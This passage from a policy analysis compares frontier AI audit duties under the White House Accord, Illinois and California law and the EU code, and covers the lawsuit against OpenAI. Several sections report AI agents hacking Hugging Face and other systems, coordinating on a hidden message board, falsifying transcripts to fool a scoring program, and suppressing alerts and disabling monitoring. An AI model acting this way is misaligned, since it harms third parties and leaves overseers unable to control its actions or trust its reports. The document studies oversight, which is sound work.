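- how much of any pledge is new money, and how many safety staff are new hires
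- the dates of each pause, the work it stopped and what the company did with the chips in the meantime

The week in July that Anthropic measured could serve as a baseline for the share of computing power used for safety. It ended just before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach, and before the employees' letter and Coxon's resignation. Repeating the measurement for several later weeks would show whether the share has changed, though Anthropic has said it would expect its figures to shift if the industry coordinated on a slower pace. Anthropic also plans to have embedded evaluators monitor the figures, and they could check them against its internal records of computing use, including how staff decided which jobs counted as safety.

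## Audit duties in the White House Accord and in law

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to admit embedded evaluators in 2026, when no American law in force required it. Illinois was the first state to pass a law requiring large frontier developers to undergo independent safety audits, starting in 2028. The White House Accord relies on promises, and California's new laws mainly regulate the auditors.

| | White House Accord | Illinois law | California's audit laws | EU Code of Practice |
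|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Six signatories | Developers of very large models with revenue above \$500 million | Auditors, and developers that choose an audit | Developers that sign it |
| What outsiders check | Whether the company's controls work as intended | Whether the company meets the law's safety duties and follows its own framework | Controls a company needs to comply with state law | The most capable models, for severe risks |
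| How often | Not stated | Every year from 2028 | No schedule | For new models, with exceptions |
| Who checks | An "independent external auditor or evaluator" | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | Auditors registered with the state, from 2029 | Qualified independent evaluators |
| What becomes public | No requirement | A summary and a redacted report | Details of each registered auditor | Summaries, where they help to assess or reduce risks |
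| What happens on refusal | No penalty | A fine of up to \$1 million, then up to \$3 million | No penalty for the developer | The developer must show in another way that it complies with the EU's AI Act |

### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

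The accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commits each company to monitoring its models during training and use, especially for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and to making sure the models do not hack into other systems. An internal team and an external auditor or evaluator each check that this monitoring works. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

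The external auditor has to judge whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If OpenAI had never meant its chain-of-thought monitors to cover the tests behind the Hugging Face attack, an auditor could truthfully have reported that the monitors were operating as intended.

The accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet regularly to write standards themselves. The four commitments set no deadline and do not require the auditor's findings to be published.

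Among the signatories, OpenAI has most clearly linked a later step to the accord, which it cited when announcing its pilots with four outside assessors. It already had a board committee for safety, so the fourth commitment required little change. Anthropic's agreements with Accenture and METR followed from a pledge it made 17 days before the signing. Google and Meta let METR examine their internal AI agents early in 2026, and xAI gave METR access to its models, but those steps also came before the accord. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord a significant positive step. Because signatories do not have to name their auditors, the public may never learn whether Google, Meta, Nvidia or xAI has hired one.

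### What Illinois requires

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, five days before OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face. According to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*, the law had broad support from both parties, and OpenAI and Anthropic approved of it. The Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

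The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit duty to "large frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above \$500 million in the previous year. From 2028, each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than \$1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

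The developer has to explain in its framework how it sets danger thresholds, protects model weights, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of internal deployment. The law leaves the content of these rules largely to the developer, so an auditor will judge it mostly against the developer's own standards.

The Act's annual audit covers the developer's compliance with "the requirements of this Section", which contains the framework, the reports on new models and the rules on truthful statements. The duty to report incidents and the protection of whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor does not have to check them. Levi and colleagues describe the audit more broadly, as covering compliance with the whole Act.

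The law gives the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can restrict copying and note-taking or require the auditor to read documents on company premises. It may pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the results, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The law does not define "financial interest", so Accenture's joint business with Anthropic might disqualify it as Anthropic's auditor, or a court might decide that the phrase covers only ownership.

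The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. It must also describe the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and information that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The state also receives the redacted version, so its officials may be no better able than the public to judge whether a redaction was fair.

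### What would change at OpenAI

Suppose OpenAI has put its current rule into its framework, so that staff have to pause an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the security alert about it is false. In June 2028, an alert leads staff to a test in which agents are using a hidden message board, much as an alert did in June 2026. The staff let the test continue for a week.

An Illinois auditor could ask for the alert, the test records and the messages in which staff decided to let the test run. If the breach was material, the auditor would have to report it, along with OpenAI's reasons and any recommendations. OpenAI would then have to publish the redacted report. The state's attorney general could also sue, because a company's failure to follow its own framework is itself a violation.

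None of OpenAI's known pilots would necessarily uncover this failure. Apollo Research has the widest remit of the four assessors, but OpenAI can withhold material from it to protect intellectual property. The Illinois law allows controls on how an auditor handles documents containing trade secrets, but it does not list withholding them among the permitted precautions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, whereas the Illinois audit covers internal deployment and does not ban publishing such results.

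The pilots go further than the Illinois audit in other ways. Apollo Research will examine whether training rewarded models for undermining their developer's control, whereas an Illinois auditor could complete the annual report without testing any models. The auditor would also find it hard to call the week-long delay a breach if OpenAI's framework said only that staff would "respond appropriately" to alerts.

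The auditor also has less freedom to publish than METR has at Anthropic. OpenAI would make the redactions, and the law does not explicitly let the auditor dispute them in public, as METR can.

OpenAI might not have to report the incident to the state. The law requires a report within 72 hours of a "critical safety incident", but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The falsified transcripts of July 2026 might have met that definition, though OpenAI could have argued that they were small experiments aimed at a scoring program.

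The fines are small. By Brundage and colleagues' cost estimates, a developer that skipped its first audit might pay no more in fines than it saved. Repeated refusals would cost up to \$3 million each, which is trivial for a company with billions in revenue. Bad publicity would probably deter a company with large business customers more than the fines would.

### California's registry and New York's missing audit

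Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. Neither requires a developer to have an audit. SB 813's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework", according to his office.

SB 813 creates a class of state-approved auditors called independent verification organisations. The final version, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), requires California's Government Operations Agency to act by 1 January 2028 to select and regulate them. The agency will also convene working groups to identify standards. An early draft gave developers a strong incentive to take part, because courts would have presumed that the developer of a model certified by an approved body had taken reasonable care, unless the person suing could show otherwise. The legislature dropped that presumption, though an audit can still help reduce a company's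 liability, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026).

AB 1405 sets up a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029, where people can also report misconduct by auditors, as CalMatters explains. After that date, nobody in California can sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term means an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. It probably excludes capability tests of new models but might include checks on whether a developer follows the safety framework that California requires it to publish, so METR could need to register for some of its work.

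Registered auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years. They cannot evaluate their own earlier work, or take on an audit if a financial, business or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also cannot assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the same company within the past 12 months. These conflict-of-interest rules are more detailed than the accord's, but a developer can avoid them by not ordering an audit.

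California requires independent audits on one subject, child safety in companion chatbots. SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September, imposes the requirement on the chatbots' operators, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). These audits don't address whether an internal model might escape control.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act came close to the Illinois model. An earlier version of the bill included an annual independent audit, but the final law omits it. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), New York's law and California's earlier frontier AI law only require developers to describe how they use third parties. A developer can comply by disclosing that third parties had a very small role.

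### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Commission published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The safety chapter calls for qualified independent evaluators to test signatories' most capable models, in addition to the companies' own tests.

The two main exceptions let a developer skip the outside evaluation if the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer looked for a qualified evaluator early enough and could not find one. The second exception allows for the shortage of evaluators, but it might also excuse a developer that found no suitable evaluator because it offered poor terms.

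Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to comply with the AI Act, under which the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue. The maximum fine would be about \$1 billion for a company with \$35 billion in revenue, roughly Anthropic's total in the year to September 2026. The EU's maximum penalty is much larger than Illinois's, but the duty it enforces is less definite.

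### Federal proposals

According to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Some members of Congress want to go further, with a bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to independent security audits, according to CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*. CIO Dive reports that OpenAI would prefer a federal assessment requirement over state rules.

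A single national rule would spare companies from preparing several similar reports each year, but it could also be much weaker than the Illinois law. Illinois lets developers comply with a federal law instead only if that law requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. Congress could override this condition by barring states from regulating frontier developers at all.

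The day after the accord, Newsom criticised the lack of federal legislation. "We have to do a lot more in the absence of federal leadership," he said, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*.

### The FTC investigation and California's lawsuit

Authorities can also act against developers under older laws that do not mention AI. An official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the investigation had started before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach.

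California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced his own investigation of the breach in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the state is asking the court to make OpenAI change its business practices and pay civil penalties. Bonta accuses the company of unfair and deceptive business practices and of creating a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers a whole community. He blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes his office calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" and saying that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous.

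Bonta's count of 80 incidents comes from OpenAI, which told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The figure counts losses of control, not confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June. No court has ruled on any of the claims.

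The state wants \$2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the penalties would total only \$400,000, though the court could also count each misleading statement separately. Bonta also asks the court to take away any profits OpenAI made from the alleged misconduct. A binding court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could affect safety more than the money would.

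OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab had identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He cited the company's stronger safeguards and its publication of technical and independent reports, which makes METR and Redwood's investigation part of OpenAI's defence.

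The case against OpenAI also draws on the company's own disclosures. Besides the count of 80 incidents, Bonta cites OpenAI's report in October that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Other developers might conclude that candour is legally risky and ask evaluators narrower questions. A legal duty to disclose would weaken the incentive to do so, because companies would also face penalties for keeping quiet.

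### Whether mandatory audits are premature

Industry groups argue that the field is not ready for a state audit system. The software trade association BSA told California's legislators that impact assessments and risk management programmes can promote responsible AI without the problems that third-party audits cause. It also welcomed amendments of 24 August that removed a proposed state commission on AI standards and provisions for the state to write minimum standards. The lack of agreed standards is a reasonable objection to mandatory audits, but it is less persuasive from BSA because it welcomed the removal of a plan to write them.

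The objection is partly valid in Illinois, where the law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have had such standards for decades, but frontier AI has nothing comparable, since even AEF-1 doesn't specify how safe a model must be. Two competent auditors could therefore disagree about whether a company's safeguards are adequate.

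But the Illinois law mostly requires auditors to answer easier questions. Even without a settled science of loss of control, an auditor can establish whether a company published its framework, reviewed it within the year and followed its own approval procedure. The lack of standards is a much better argument against a law that required auditors to certify a model as safe.

A shortage of auditors is also less of an obstacle than it appears. If ten developers fall under the law and each audit takes six people four months, as Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI did, the audits would require 240 months of work a year, or 20 full-time auditors. METR and Accenture's Faculty together already employ many times that number. Few of these people have the right experience, and many are busy with other work, but a requirement that starts in 2028 gives firms a reason to train more.

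A bigger danger is that mandatory audits will make frameworks vaguer. Illinois can fine a company for breaking its own rules, so a company that writes precise rules takes a greater legal risk than one that promises to act "as appropriate". A developer can also loosen its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Minimum requirements for the contents of frameworks would reduce this problem, and California's working groups could help identify them.

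Auditors can ask better questions in a voluntary audit than in a compliance audit, but a developer can decline to answer or choose a different evaluator the following year. In CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the public could not expect the industry to "grade its own homework". Her law does not stop a developer from doing so, but the Illinois law does, despite its gaps. There is a stronger case for starting with a limited compliance audit than for waiting until experts agree on how to measure every danger.

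### How far law explains the companies' steps

No American audit requirement was in effect in 2026, so the law cannot have required the embedded evaluations. Companies may still have been preparing for future requirements. OpenAI and Anthropic had approved of the Illinois law and knew in July that they would probably face annual audits from 2028. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before then.

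This explains the pilots only in part. A company preparing for the Illinois law would ask an auditor to check whether it follows its own framework, but OpenAI's assessors mainly study its models and tests. Anthropic's arrangement is closer to such an audit, because Amodei wanted evaluators to check whether the company kept its safety commitments.

The timing also gives little reason to think that law played a leading role in the September pledges. Newsom signed the auditor laws three days before Amodei and Altman made their promises, but those laws required nothing of developers, and the accord came after the pledges. The companies may have influenced the state. According to Mondaq, Newsom issued an order on 18 September, six days after the pledges, that brought forward some of the laws' deadlines by about a year and raised the possibility of placing approved auditors inside frontier developers.

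Legal pressure probably had more effect on what OpenAI disclosed. A company that expects investigators to obtain its records has a good reason to publish its own account first. On 16 September, OpenAI adopted a framework for disclosing incidents and promised to lean towards transparency even when an incident's significance was uncertain, CNA reports. The breach had already damaged public trust, which gave OpenAI another reason to disclose more.

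Insiders may have had more effect on the law than it has had on the companies. Illinois will require large developers to give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns internally, with monthly updates on what the company has done. It also bars retaliation against staff who report catastrophic dangers to managers or to state or federal authorities. These rules resemble the demands in "Right to Warn", a 2024 letter by employees, though there is no direct evidence that the letter led to them. The law's protection does not cover reports to outside evaluators, or even to the auditor it requires, so it would not clearly have protected Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI dismissed after he talked to METR.
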